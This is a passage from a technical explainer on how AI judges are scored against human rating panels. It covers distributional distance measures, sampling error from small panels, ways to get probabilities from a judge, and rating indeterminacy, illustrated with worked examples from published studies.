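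Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of difficulty, but the dataset's design probably strengthened the relationship between the two. To check the annotators, the dataset included some random continuations and some close paraphrases of the original turn. People agreed most on these deliberately easy items, so the items should be overrepresented in the unanimous group and raise the judge's score there.

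On ordered scales, a judge can agree less with people on items where the people agree with each other. In SummEval, three experts rated the coherence of each of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. Elangovan and colleagues compared the experts' median scores with Mistral Large's scores. Alpha was 0.35 on summaries where all three experts gave the same score and 0.55 on those where they gave three different scores. The judge's rank correlation with the experts was slightly higher on the unanimous summaries (0.62 compared with 0.57), so it could still tell better summaries from worse ones.

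A likely explanation is that Mistral avoided both ends of the scale, where the experts agreed most often. It never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24 percent of the summaries. Its overall alpha of 0.49 was only slightly below the experts' 0.55, so an evaluator who looked only at those figures could easily miss the problem. A prompt that describes what deserves a 1 or a 5 may fix it.

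The clearest failure in Elangovan and colleagues' analysis comes from DICES, in which at least 100 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". Llama 3 70B agreed with people less often when they agreed more with one another. It matched the most common answer on 43 percent of the conversations where 40 to 60 percent of people gave that answer, 39 percent where 60 to 80 percent did, and 34 percent where at least 80 percent did. In the last group its alpha was −0.41, well below chance. If the model had struggled only with contested conversations, it should have done better on the clear ones. It may have misunderstood the question or applied a very different standard of safety.

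No conversation in DICES received a unanimous rating, mainly because the panels were so large. If 95 percent of people would give the same verdict on an item, five randomly chosen people will be unanimous 77 percent of the time, but 100 people less than 1 percent of the time. Small panels, by contrast, can be unanimous even about contested items. When opinion is split 60–40, a panel of five is unanimous about 9 percent of the time and a panel of three 28 percent of the time. A judge that contradicts three unanimous people may therefore be agreeing with a large minority of the population, whereas one that contradicts 80 of 100 people almost certainly disagrees with most of the population.

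## Comparing the judge with the full distribution of votes

A judge that returns only one verdict can't show how contested a reply is. If the judge instead gives a probability for each verdict, the evaluator can use a distributional measure, which calculates how far those probabilities are from the panel's vote distribution.

### Three ways to get probabilities from a judge

The simplest method is to run the judge many times on the same item at a temperature above zero and count the verdicts. If 14 of 20 runs return "acceptable", the judge's probability for that verdict is 0.7.

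Token probabilities give a similar figure from a single run. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The evaluator takes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the point where the verdict would appear and rescales them so they add up to 1.

The evaluator can also ask the judge for a forecast, such as "What percentage of people would call this reply acceptable?", and use the number it writes.

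Repeated runs and token probabilities normally measure how settled the judge is on its own verdict, not how much people disagree. A judge may waver on whether a reply gives the right boiling point for an obscure solvent, although every panelist with a reference table would give the same answer. It may also call a joke about religion inoffensive in all 20 runs when two people in five are offended by it. Of these methods, only the forecast requires the judge to estimate how people would vote.

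A well-calibrated judge can still fail to capture how people's votes are distributed. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80 percent of the items where it is 80 percent confident. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item where 60 percent of people choose the majority label. A model that predicts this label with complete confidence has no calibration error on the item, but it misses the 40 percent who disagree. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) cites an earlier argument by Baan and colleagues that, for this reason, the usual calibration score cannot capture human disagreement.

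The three methods can produce very different distributions from the same model. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities were far from the probability in the prompt. It came much closer when it wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the probability.

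Meister and colleagues then asked models to predict how groups of people had answered questions about politics, cultural values and books. They measured the error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. GPT-4's average error was 0.55 with token probabilities, 0.28 when it wrote 30 simulated answers, and 0.23 when it stated the percentages. Giving every option the same probability would have produced an error of 0.36, so an evaluator who looked only at token probabilities would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 could not predict the answers better than a uniform guess. Much of the error in the token probabilities came from overconfidence. Temperature scaling, which flattens the probabilities by a fitted amount, reduced it to 0.27.

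Ni and colleagues found a similar advantage for stated percentages on rating tasks closer to a judge's work: hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared stated percentages with ten repeated runs in 120 matched settings. Stated percentages were closer to the human vote shares in 92.5 percent of the settings on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3 percent on items that divided people. With the same models, repeated runs usually predicted the majority label better. An evaluator who needs both a label and a measure of disagreement may therefore have to ask the judge for each separately.

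### Measuring the distance

Let *p*_v be the share of panelists who chose verdict *v*, and *q*_v the judge's probability for it. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |*p*_v − *q*_v|

It runs from 0 to 1. With only two verdicts, it is the difference between the panel's share of "acceptable" votes and the judge's probability of "acceptable".

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities by their ratio, and it has two directions:

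KL(panel‖judge) = Σ *p*_v log₂(*p*_v ÷ *q*_v)

KL(judge‖panel) = Σ *q*_v log₂(*q*_v ÷ *p*_v)

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, *m*_v = (*p*_v + *q*_v) ÷ 2:

JS = ½ KL(panel‖*m*) + ½ KL(judge‖*m*)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Some papers use natural logarithms, and some report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

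For a yes-or-no question, squared error is (*p* − *q*)², where *p* is the share of the panel that voted "acceptable" and *q* is the probability the judge gave that verdict. Some papers add up the squared errors for both verdicts, which doubles the figure.

Item 5 of the ten-reply example has three votes for "acceptable" and two against. The table shows how four possible judges would score on it.

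| Judge's probability of "acceptable" | TV | KL(panel‖judge) | KL(judge‖panel) | JS | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.60 | infinite | 1.32 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

KL(panel‖judge) is infinite whenever the judge gives zero probability to a verdict that at least one panelist chose. On item 5, it therefore scores judge A, which sides with the majority, no better than judge C, which sides with the minority. One such item makes the average over the set infinite. Evaluators can avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the result depends heavily on the number they choose. If judge A's 0 for "not acceptable" becomes 0.01, its divergence on item 5 is 1.70. If it becomes 0.001, the divergence is 3.02.

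Reversing the direction moves the problem to unanimous items. If all five panelists accept a reply and the judge gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.95, KL(judge‖panel) is infinite because the panel's share for the other verdict is zero. That is a harsh penalty for a sensible forecast, since a sixth person might well have rejected the reply. The other measures in the table are always finite.

Cross-entropy, a common measure related to KL(panel‖judge), has the further drawback that a perfect match doesn't score zero. A judge that exactly matches the panel's 0.6 on item 5 has a cross-entropy of 0.97. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for systems that predict human disagreement. Its organizers had used cross-entropy in earlier years but dropped it because it gave counterintuitive results. They switched to Manhattan distance,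 which is twice the total variation distance, and to Wasserstein distance for ordered scales.

Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart two scores are. Picture each distribution as a pile of earth spread along the scale. The distance is the least amount of work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the share moved times the number of points it moves. For a scale with one-point steps, this equals

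W = Σ |*F*_panel(*k*) − *F*_judge(*k*)|

where *F*(*k*) is the total probability of scores up to *k*. Suppose three panelists give a reply 4 out of 5 and two give it 5. A judge that is certain of 3 and a judge that is certain of 1 both have a total variation distance of 1, because neither gives any probability to a score that a panelist chose. Their Wasserstein distances are 1.4 and 3.4. The maximum depends on the length of the scale (4 on a five-point scale), so results from different scales are not directly comparable.

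### Why agreement rates favor the majority verdict

Over the ten replies, the mean total variation distance is 0.18 for judge A, 0.28 for judge B and 0.24 for judge C. These figures add nothing to the share of individual votes each judge matches, because for any judge that gives each verdict with certainty, the distance is 1 minus that share. The measure adds information only when a judge assigns probability to more than one verdict. A judge that stated the panel's vote share on every reply would have a distance of 0.

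That judge's probabilities are exactly right, but if it had to return a single verdict and drew it at random according to the vote shares, it would match 76 percent of the votes, compared with judge A's 82 percent. As with the human baselines, a judge scored on its matches with individual people does better by always siding with the majority.

Squared error does not have this flaw. If each "acceptable" vote on item 5 counts as 1 and each vote against as 0, the average squared difference between the votes and *q* is 0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*². It is 0.40 when *q* is 1 and falls to its minimum, 0.24, when *q* is 0.6, the actual share of "acceptable" votes. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if a forecaster gets the best expected result by giving the true probability. Cross-entropy is also a proper scoring rule, despite its other drawbacks.

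### Sampling error in small panels

At best, a judge can be expected to estimate correctly the share of the whole population that would accept the reply. Five people chosen at random often won't reproduce that share, so the judge can reach a distance of 0 from a five-person panel only by luck or by having access to the votes.

Suppose 60 percent of the population would accept a reply and the judge states exactly 0.6. The panel's share can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Multiplying the distance in each case by its probability gives

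0.010 × 0.6 + 0.077 × 0.4 + 0.230 × 0.2 + 0.346 × 0 + 0.259 × 0.2 + 0.078 × 0.4 = 0.17

A judge with perfect knowledge of public opinion is therefore 0.17 away from the panel on average. The table gives this average distance for other panel sizes, and for a reply that 90 percent of people would accept.

| Votes per item | Perfect judge's mean TV, population split 60–40 | Population split 90–10 |
|---|---|---|
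| 3 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Adding more items does not remove this error, because the distance on each item is always positive and so can't cancel out.

With small panels, total variation distance can favor an overconfident judge. When 90 percent of people would accept a reply, all five members of a panel accept it 59 percent of the time. A judge that puts the probability of acceptance at 1 has an average distance of 0.10 from the panel, while a judge that correctly puts it at 0.9 has an average distance of 0.12. An evaluator with five votes per item would therefore prefer the first judge, even though it gives no probability to rejection and 10 percent of people would reject the reply.

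The effect on squared error is easier to calculate and correct. Let *s* be the panel's share of "acceptable" votes, *p* the population's share and *n* the number of votes. A single vote, counted as 1 or 0, has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the average of *n* independent votes has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. To find the expected squared error, write *s* − *q* as (*s* − *p*) + (*p* − *q*) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because *s* equals *p* on average, which leaves

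expected (*s* − *q*)² = (*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

The first term is the judge's real error and the second is sampling error. The evaluator doesn't know *p* but can estimate the second term from the votes as *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1). The divisor is *n* − 1 because *s*(1 − *s*) slightly underestimates *p*(1 − *p*) on average. The corrected squared error is then

(*s* − *q*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)

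The correction is 0.24 ÷ 4 = 0.06 on a 3–2 item, 0.04 on a 4–1 item and 0 on a unanimous item. Its average over the ten replies is 0.03. Subtracting it lowers judge A's mean squared error from 0.06 to 0.03, B's from 0.16 to 0.13 and C's from 0.12 to 0.09. The judge that copied the vote shares gets −0.03, although a true mean squared error can't be negative. The correction fails here because the formula assumes that the judge's probabilities don't depend on the panel's votes. The same problem would arise if an evaluator tuned a judge on the votes later used to test it.

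Repeated sampling of the judge adds its own error. If *q* comes from *r* runs, the expected squared error rises by a further *q*(1 − *q*)/*r*. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 draws from the correct distribution would score a total variation distance of 0.115 on their survey questions.

Evaluators with many votes per item can also estimate the sampling error directly, by randomly splitting each panel in half and measuring the distance between the halves. This distance must be scaled down to give a human floor, because each half is noisier than the full panel and the comparison includes the noise from both. On average, the distance between halves is four times a perfect judge's distance from the full panel for squared error, and about twice for total variation distance.

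The distance between two full panels is a more lenient standard. If the population splits 60–40, two panels of five are 0.24 apart on average, while a perfect judge is 0.17 from one panel on average. A judge at 0.20 would be closer to the panel than another five people typically would be, but could still improve.

Ignoring this floor can produce false results as well as pessimistic ones. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compares simulated answers with those of real survey subgroups, some as small as 20 people. It reports that sampling noise in the small groups created spurious findings until the researchers corrected for it.

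These methods correct only for chance in who was on the panel, so they still count careless votes as disagreement. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates both effects together, using a model in which each annotator has some chance of giving a random label. The estimated ceiling on how well any system could predict the labels depended substantially on the choice of statistical estimator. Reports of a human ceiling from small panels therefore need to state how it was estimated.

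### More items or more votes per item

An evaluator who can pay for 1,000 votes could collect one vote on each of 1,000 replies, five on each of 200, or 100 on each of ten. The best choice depends on the measure.

For the rate at which a judge matches a randomly chosen person, more items are better. With *N* items and *K* votes on each, the variance of the estimate is

(variance between items) ÷ *N* + (variance between votes on the same item) ÷ (*N* × *K*)

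The total number of votes, *N* × *K*, is fixed, so the second term doesn't change. The first term is smallest when every vote is on a different item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about using human ratings to rank systems. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on each of half as many documents.

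Other work instead recommends collecting more responses per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a simulation to real collections of ratings, including one of toxic comments with five ratings each. They simulated two models, one whose responses followed the same distribution as the human ratings and one whose responses differed slightly, then checked how reliably a significance test could tell them apart. For many common metrics, five to ten responses per item were not enough. With a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than spreading them over more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also favors more responses per item, combined with metrics that are sensitive to the whole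 distribution. It adds that accounting for the habits of individual raters makes significant results harder to obtain, so evaluations need larger budgets.

These recommendations conflict less than they seem. Homan and colleagues used, as one of their main metrics, the distance between each item's average human rating and the model's. Like total variation distance, this distance contains sampling error that only more votes per item can reduce. Their results also depend on assumptions about how ratings of a single item are distributed. They could not check these assumptions because no available dataset had enough ratings per item.

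With a large set of items, an evaluator can use squared error to tell which of two judges is closer to the population's vote shares, even with only one vote per item. The sampling term *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is the same for both judges, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one judge's average error from the other's. One vote per item isn't enough to measure how close either judge is, or to identify which items divide people, because the correction requires at least two.

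### Pooling items into bins

About three votes per item are too few to estimate each item's distribution, so Elangovan and colleagues propose pooling similar items. For their binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, the evaluator groups items into bins by the most common human verdict, or by the median human score on an ordered scale. Within each bin, the evaluator combines all the human votes into one distribution and all the judge's verdicts into another, then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. The final score is the average of these divergences, weighted by the number of items in each bin.

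In the ten-reply example, the "acceptable" bin holds items 1 to 6, where 24 of the 30 votes (80 percent) are for "acceptable". Judge A accepts all six replies, judge B accepts five and judge C accepts four. The other bin holds items 7 to 10, where 3 of the 20 votes (15 percent) are for "acceptable". Judges A and B accept none of these replies and judge C accepts one.

| | Panel | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
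|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" in bin 1 | 80% | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| "Acceptable" in bin 2 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Binned JS divergence | – | 0.097 | 0.033 | 0.014 |

Judge A comes last even though it has the lowest mean total variation distance of the three. Judge B beats A because B mistakenly rejected item 1, a reply that all five panelists accepted. That rejection brings B's share of rejections in the bin close to the panel's, although the panel's rejections were for other replies. B would have received the same score if it had instead rejected item 5, which two panelists also rejected.

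Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can hide large discrepancies on individual items, and recommend also reporting results for items on which people agreed. In their data, for example, Mistral Large's binned divergence for the coherence of summaries was 0.36 overall but 0.69 on the summaries that all three experts scored the same.

Binned divergence can also rank judges differently from agreement rates. On 38 MT-Bench comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-4 as the judge matched the human majority 61 percent of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 50 percent, but Sonnet had the better binned divergence, 0.13 compared with 0.18. GPT-4 picked its own replies as the winner 74 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the human majority and 45 percent for Sonnet. The share of wins Sonnet gave GPT-4 was therefore closer to the human share, even though Sonnet matched the majority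 on fewer comparisons. Binned divergence suits an evaluator who will report only totals, such as the share of users who prefer one chatbot, but it is a poor guide to a judge's verdicts on particular replies.

All these measures treat the panel's votes as a full record of what its members think. Guerdan and colleagues found that using them can lead to choosing the wrong judge when people had to pick one verdict but considered several reasonable.

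### Can trained systems predict the votes?

The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe is the broadest test of systems built to predict vote distributions. Fifteen teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets. The systems had to give a probability for every label on each item. The baseline gave every item the most frequent distribution in the training data.

| Task | Scale and distance | Best score | Baseline | Random |
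|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies | Yes or no, TV | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Sarcasm in replies | 1 to 6, Wasserstein | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Paraphrases | −5 to 5, Wasserstein | 0.98 | 3.23 | 3.35 |

The irony scores here are half the published Manhattan distances, to make them comparable with the other total variation distances. The best system improved on the baseline by only 0.05. But the irony items averaged about five votes each, and the sampling error for five votes on a yes-or-no item is between 0.12 and 0.19 unless opinion is more lopsided than 90–10. Much of the best system's error may therefore come from the small panels.

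The large improvement on paraphrases is less encouraging because it came from learning the habits of four particular people, which is easier than predicting how a new panel will vote. The same four people rated every item in both the training and the test data. The three leading systems all used the annotators' written explanations of their ratings, and they predicted each annotator's rating separately before combining the predictions. Leonardelli and colleagues name the lack of unseen annotators as a limitation.

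### How judges do without training on the votes

Most AI judges receive only instructions and no training on the panel's votes. Ni and colleagues tested language models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters this way, giving them the original annotation guidelines and asking them to consider why people might disagree.

One test used only items on which between a third and a half of the panelists disagreed with the majority. A judge that answered "50 percent" every time would be wrong by at most 0.17 on any item. The models' average error was between 0.19 and 0.29, depending on task and prompt. A few of the best individual results were slightly below 0.17.

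The comparison with a constant answer is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers selected divided items without telling them. Selecting items by their votes also includes some on which the panel was more divided than the population. When 80 percent of people hold the same view, a panel of five still splits 3–2 about a quarter of the time, and a judge that correctly estimates 80 percent looks too confident. These effects make the models' errors look larger than they are, though the study doesn't show by how much.

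Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Reasoning models came closer to the vote shares than chat models in only 18 percent of matched comparisons on the divided items, but in 62 percent on random items. Asking the chat models to think step by step before answering improved their predictions on divided items in 70 percent of comparisons, so reasoning in itself was not harmful. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model had given different predictions. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines and made its prediction as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model took people's different backgrounds into account. The reasoning models' approach would help a judge enforce a written policy but make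 it worse at forecasting public reaction.

Moral dilemmas produce a similar pattern. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge each other's behavior, together with 51,776 human verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They ran each model as many times as there were human verdicts, at temperature 1, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. The average difference was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Drawing verdicts from a group of different models reduced the difference to 0.22.

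The models did well when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the difference between the models and the people rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the group. Sampling error can't account for this. Each dilemma had an average of 32 human verdicts and 32 model runs, and with samples of that size, a model that perfectly reproduced an even split would differ from the people by only about 0.10. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often gave the same verdict in most runs, usually "acceptable".

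Their comparison has two weaknesses. The models judged versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to disguise their origin, while the forum's users judged the original posts, so some of the gap may come from details lost in rewriting. The experiment also used repeated runs, which did worse in Ni and colleagues' comparison. The same models might have predicted the split more accurately if asked for a percentage.

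A panel of AI judges does not necessarily reproduce the human spread either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the votes of nine models with 100 human votes on each of 1,000 of Nie and colleagues' items. The average total variation distance was 0.19 on the third of items where people agreed most, 0.26 on the middle third and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least. The paper attributes the increase to judges making the same errors and settling on one answer together. Some of the increase would occur even if the judges voted independently in the same proportions as people, because nine votes are a small sample and sampling error grows with disagreement. If people split 50–40–10 among the three answers, nine such votes would be 0.17 from the true shares on average. The judges' shared errors would then account for about half of the distance on the most contested items.

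### Personas and training on human votes

Having the judge play a different person in each run did not solve this problem when Russo and colleagues tried it. They used ages and genders drawn from the forum's users, and profiles inferred from users' posting histories. Both kinds of persona did slightly worse than the GPT models without personas.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos offer a possible reason. They asked eight models to predict how Americans with particular combinations of characteristics, such as Black Republicans, had answered opinion surveys. In the real data, the effects of two characteristics roughly added up, but the models tended to use one characteristic and ignore the other. For 75 to 81 percent of the subgroup answers tested, a model's error was closer to its error for one characteristic alone than to the sum of its errors for both. Calibration tests showed that this figure would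 be about 40 percent for a model that combined characteristics properly and 84 percent for a model that always ignored one of them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than the older models. The result also held whether the researchers asked for percentages, simulated one person at a time or read token probabilities. A panel of AI personas defined by such combinations would probably vary less than their descriptions suggest.

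Training on individual human votes has worked better, though a model can have low error without having learned what divides people. Ni and colleagues trained two small language models on thousands of items with repeated human ratings. When people were divided over which chatbot reply they preferred, one of the models, ModernBERT, had an error of 0.09, half that of the best large model. But on randomly chosen items, its predictions of disagreement had almost no correlation (0.003) with actual disagreement. It seems to have reached its low error by making middling predictions for every item. On hate speech, the other small model had a correlation of 0.55, so it had learned to recognize contested posts.

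*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) describes a more recent method that adjusts an existing judge. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a small component that alters the signals passing through one of the model's layers. The component learns from individual ratings and needs no human votes on new items. The researchers tested it on 14 sets of ratings, using Jensen–Shannon distance with natural logarithms. A judge that gives the majority verdict with certainty is 0.40 from the human votes on an item split 3–2. The token probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, were on average 0.57 from the human ratings. The best method that adjusted only those probabilities reduced the distance to 0.38, and the new component reduced it to 0.35. Retraining the model on the ratings reduced it further, but required training about 88 times as many parameters.

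Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting the output probabilities, which an evaluator can do without access to the model's internal layers. The remaining error is hard to estimate on sets with only a few ratings per item, and Lyu and colleagues note that such ratings may differ from the population's. The result on Nie and colleagues' items is easier to interpret because each item has 100 votes. The distance on those items fell from 0.37 to 0.20, while sampling error alone would produce a distance of roughly 0.04.

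## Letting raters name every acceptable verdict

A forced-choice form requires panelists to pick either "toxic" or "not toxic", even if they could defend both. Suppose a chatbot repeats a slur to explain why people find it hurtful, and the instructions don't specify an audience. A panelist may think the reply is toxic for a general audience but harmless in a history lesson. If she votes "not toxic", her vote looks the same as one from a panelist who thinks the reply is harmless in any setting. Even a perfect forecast of the vote distribution would not show how many panelists could defend both verdicts.

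Guerdan and colleagues use the term rating indeterminacy for cases where more than one verdict is reasonable. A person and a language model may both accept the same two verdicts but pick different ones when they must choose. Measures based on forced choices count this as disagreement. They can also give a high score to a judge that picks the same verdicts as the panel but differs from it on which verdicts are reasonable.

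The proposed remedy is to ask human raters and AI judges for a response set, meaning every verdict they find acceptable, instead of a single verdict. On a yes-or-no question about toxicity, the three possible sets are only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both.

### How response sets turn into votes

Guerdan and colleagues model each vote in two steps, an approach they introduced in an early draft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025). A rater first forms a response set and then picks one verdict from it. For a given item, let θ be the share of people who hold each response set. A matrix F gives the probability that someone with a particular set picks a particular verdict. The vote distribution O is then

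O = Fθ

Suppose 25 percent of people consider only "toxic" reasonable, 45 percent consider only "not toxic" reasonable, and 30 percent accept both. If people who accept both choose at random, the share of votes for "toxic" is

0.25 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.40

The model also calculates what share of people find each verdict reasonable by adding the shares for the sets that contain it. This gives 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 for "toxic" and 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75 for "not toxic". These total more than 1 because people who accept both verdicts count toward each.

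An operator might block any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. This reply qualifies at 55 percent, but an operator who looked only at the votes would see 40 percent and let it through.

The full model has a second matrix for careless ratings, such as when a panelist overlooks a reading they would have accepted on reflection. The main experiments leave this matrix out.

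### Why votes cannot reveal response sets

Very different populations can produce the same votes. In each row of this table, 40 percent of people vote "toxic":

| How people who accept both verdicts vote | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Votes for "toxic" | Consider "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 45% | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| Always "not toxic" | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
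| Nobody accepts both | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Asking more people would not help, since even a panel of thousands would split about 40–60 in all three cases.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without careless votes, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible response set has its own option on the form. A yes-or-no question is not fully specified because it has no option for "both". Adding "maybe", and telling raters to choose it whenever both verdicts are reasonable, would fix this. For comparisons between two replies, a clearly defined "tie" option solves the same problem.

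The reason is that there are two unknowns and only one independent measurement. The shares of votes for "toxic" and "not toxic" add up to 100 percent, so knowing one gives the other. The shares of people holding the three response sets also add up to 100 percent, so two of them have to be known to work out the third.

Knowing how people choose when they accept both verdicts isn't enough either. If they choose at random, the 30 percent in the first row cast the same votes as 15 percent who accept only "toxic" and 15 percent who accept only "not toxic". Replacing them with those two groups gives the population in the third row.

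An evaluator needs to know how many of the people who voted "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues call this share β. It gives

share who consider "toxic" reasonable = votes for "toxic" + β × votes for "not toxic"

In the first row, 60 percent of raters voted "not toxic", and a quarter of those (15 percent of all raters) also accept "toxic". β is therefore 0.25, and the formula gives 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.55. β is 0.50 in the second row and 0 in the third.

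A "maybe" option works only if raters use it as instructed. If some choose it because they don't understand the reply, the evaluator again can't tell what the votes mean. For a filter, a simpler instruction may be enough: "Vote 'toxic' if you could reasonably defend that verdict." The votes then directly measure the share of people who consider "toxic" reasonable, but not how many of them would also accept "not toxic".

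### How forced choices can reverse a ranking

Guerdan and colleagues illustrate the problem with one item and two judges, W and Z. The two options, unnamed in their example, are "toxic" and "not toxic" here. The judges' percentages are calculated over repeated runs.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Choice when both are reasonable | Votes for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | "Not toxic" | 40% |
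| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | "Toxic" | 50% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | "Toxic" | 40% |

Judge W has the same response sets as people but chooses differently when both verdicts are reasonable. Judge Z has very different response sets, yet its votes match people's exactly. The KL divergence between the judge's votes and people's, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0 for judge Z and about 0.02 for judge W, so it wrongly ranks Z above W.

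Guerdan and colleagues recommend a measure that compares the share of people who consider each verdict reasonable with the share of the judge's runs that do. It squares the difference for each verdict, adds the squares, and averages over items. Judge W scores 0 on this item. Judge Z considers "toxic" reasonable in 40 percent of runs and "not toxic" in all of them, compared with 50 and 60 percent of people, so it scores 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. The paper gives 0.01 because it counts the runs that accept both verdicts only toward "toxic", and correcting the figure makes its example stronger.

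Guerdan and colleagues also prove that two measures will rank some pair of judges in opposite orders on some set of ratings, unless a better score on one measure always means a better score on the other. The proof puts all the weight on a single item, so it shows that reversals are possible but not that they are common.

The ten-reply example shows how much can depend on β, the share of people voting "acceptable" who would also consider "not acceptable" reasonable. Suppose β is the same for every reply, and the operator wants to block a reply when at least half of the panel considers "not acceptable" reasonable. Each judge blocks the replies it calls "not acceptable".

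| β | Replies the panel would block | Judge A's correct decisions | Judge B's | Judge C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The votes are identical in every row, but judge C overtakes judge A when β reaches one sixth, because the operator should then block items 5 and 6. Judge C rejected both replies, while judge A followed the majority and accepted them.

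A simpler measure, coverage, checks only whether the judge's verdict is one that enough raters consider reasonable. If both verdicts are reasonable on items 5, 6 and 7, judges A and C each score 10 out of 10, as would a judge that tossed a coin on those three and followed the majority on the rest. Coverage is therefore a sensible way to find indefensible verdicts, but it is little help in predicting how a judge will treat contested replies.

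### Experiments on 11 rating tasks

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks based on existing human votes. Three tasks concern whether one text follows from or explains another, four concern the quality of news summaries, and two concern replies in conversations. The other two concern toxicity in online comments and the factual accuracy of summaries in QAGS. Where the paper gives a figure, the number of human votes per item ranges from three to 100.

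The detailed results cover eight commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers took about 200 items from each task and ran every model ten times per item with two prompts. The models had to give the best verdict under one prompt and every verdict that could reasonably apply under the other.

They then chose the best judge according to each agreement measure and checked how well it did at two jobs:

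- **Filtering.** A judge decides which replies to block. Its score is the share of replies on which it makes the same decision as people. Both decisions depend on whether the share who consider "toxic" reasonable reaches a threshold, which the operator sets.
- **Estimating prevalence.** A judge estimates how many of a chatbot's replies have some property, such as toxicity. Its error is the difference between its estimate and the one based on people's response sets. Red-teamers use such estimates to report how often their attacks succeed.

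Models varied widely in how they handled replies for which they judged both verdicts reasonable. For judgments of summary fluency, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, so two models with the same votes could have very different response sets.

The final version of the paper, which covers nine models, reports that standard validation selected judges that performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets. The early draft, which tested five models on toxicity alone, put the largest gap at 34 percent. Both figures are worst cases. In one of the paper's examples, choosing a judge by KL(judge‖panel) selected GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 0.28. The paper calls this 28 percent, but it is 28 percentage points.

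There was no reversal on SNLI, where the same judge ranked best by Cohen's kappa and by error in estimated prevalence, at least when the researchers assumed that people's forced choices fully represented their views. But in an example on the project's code page, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced-choice validation.

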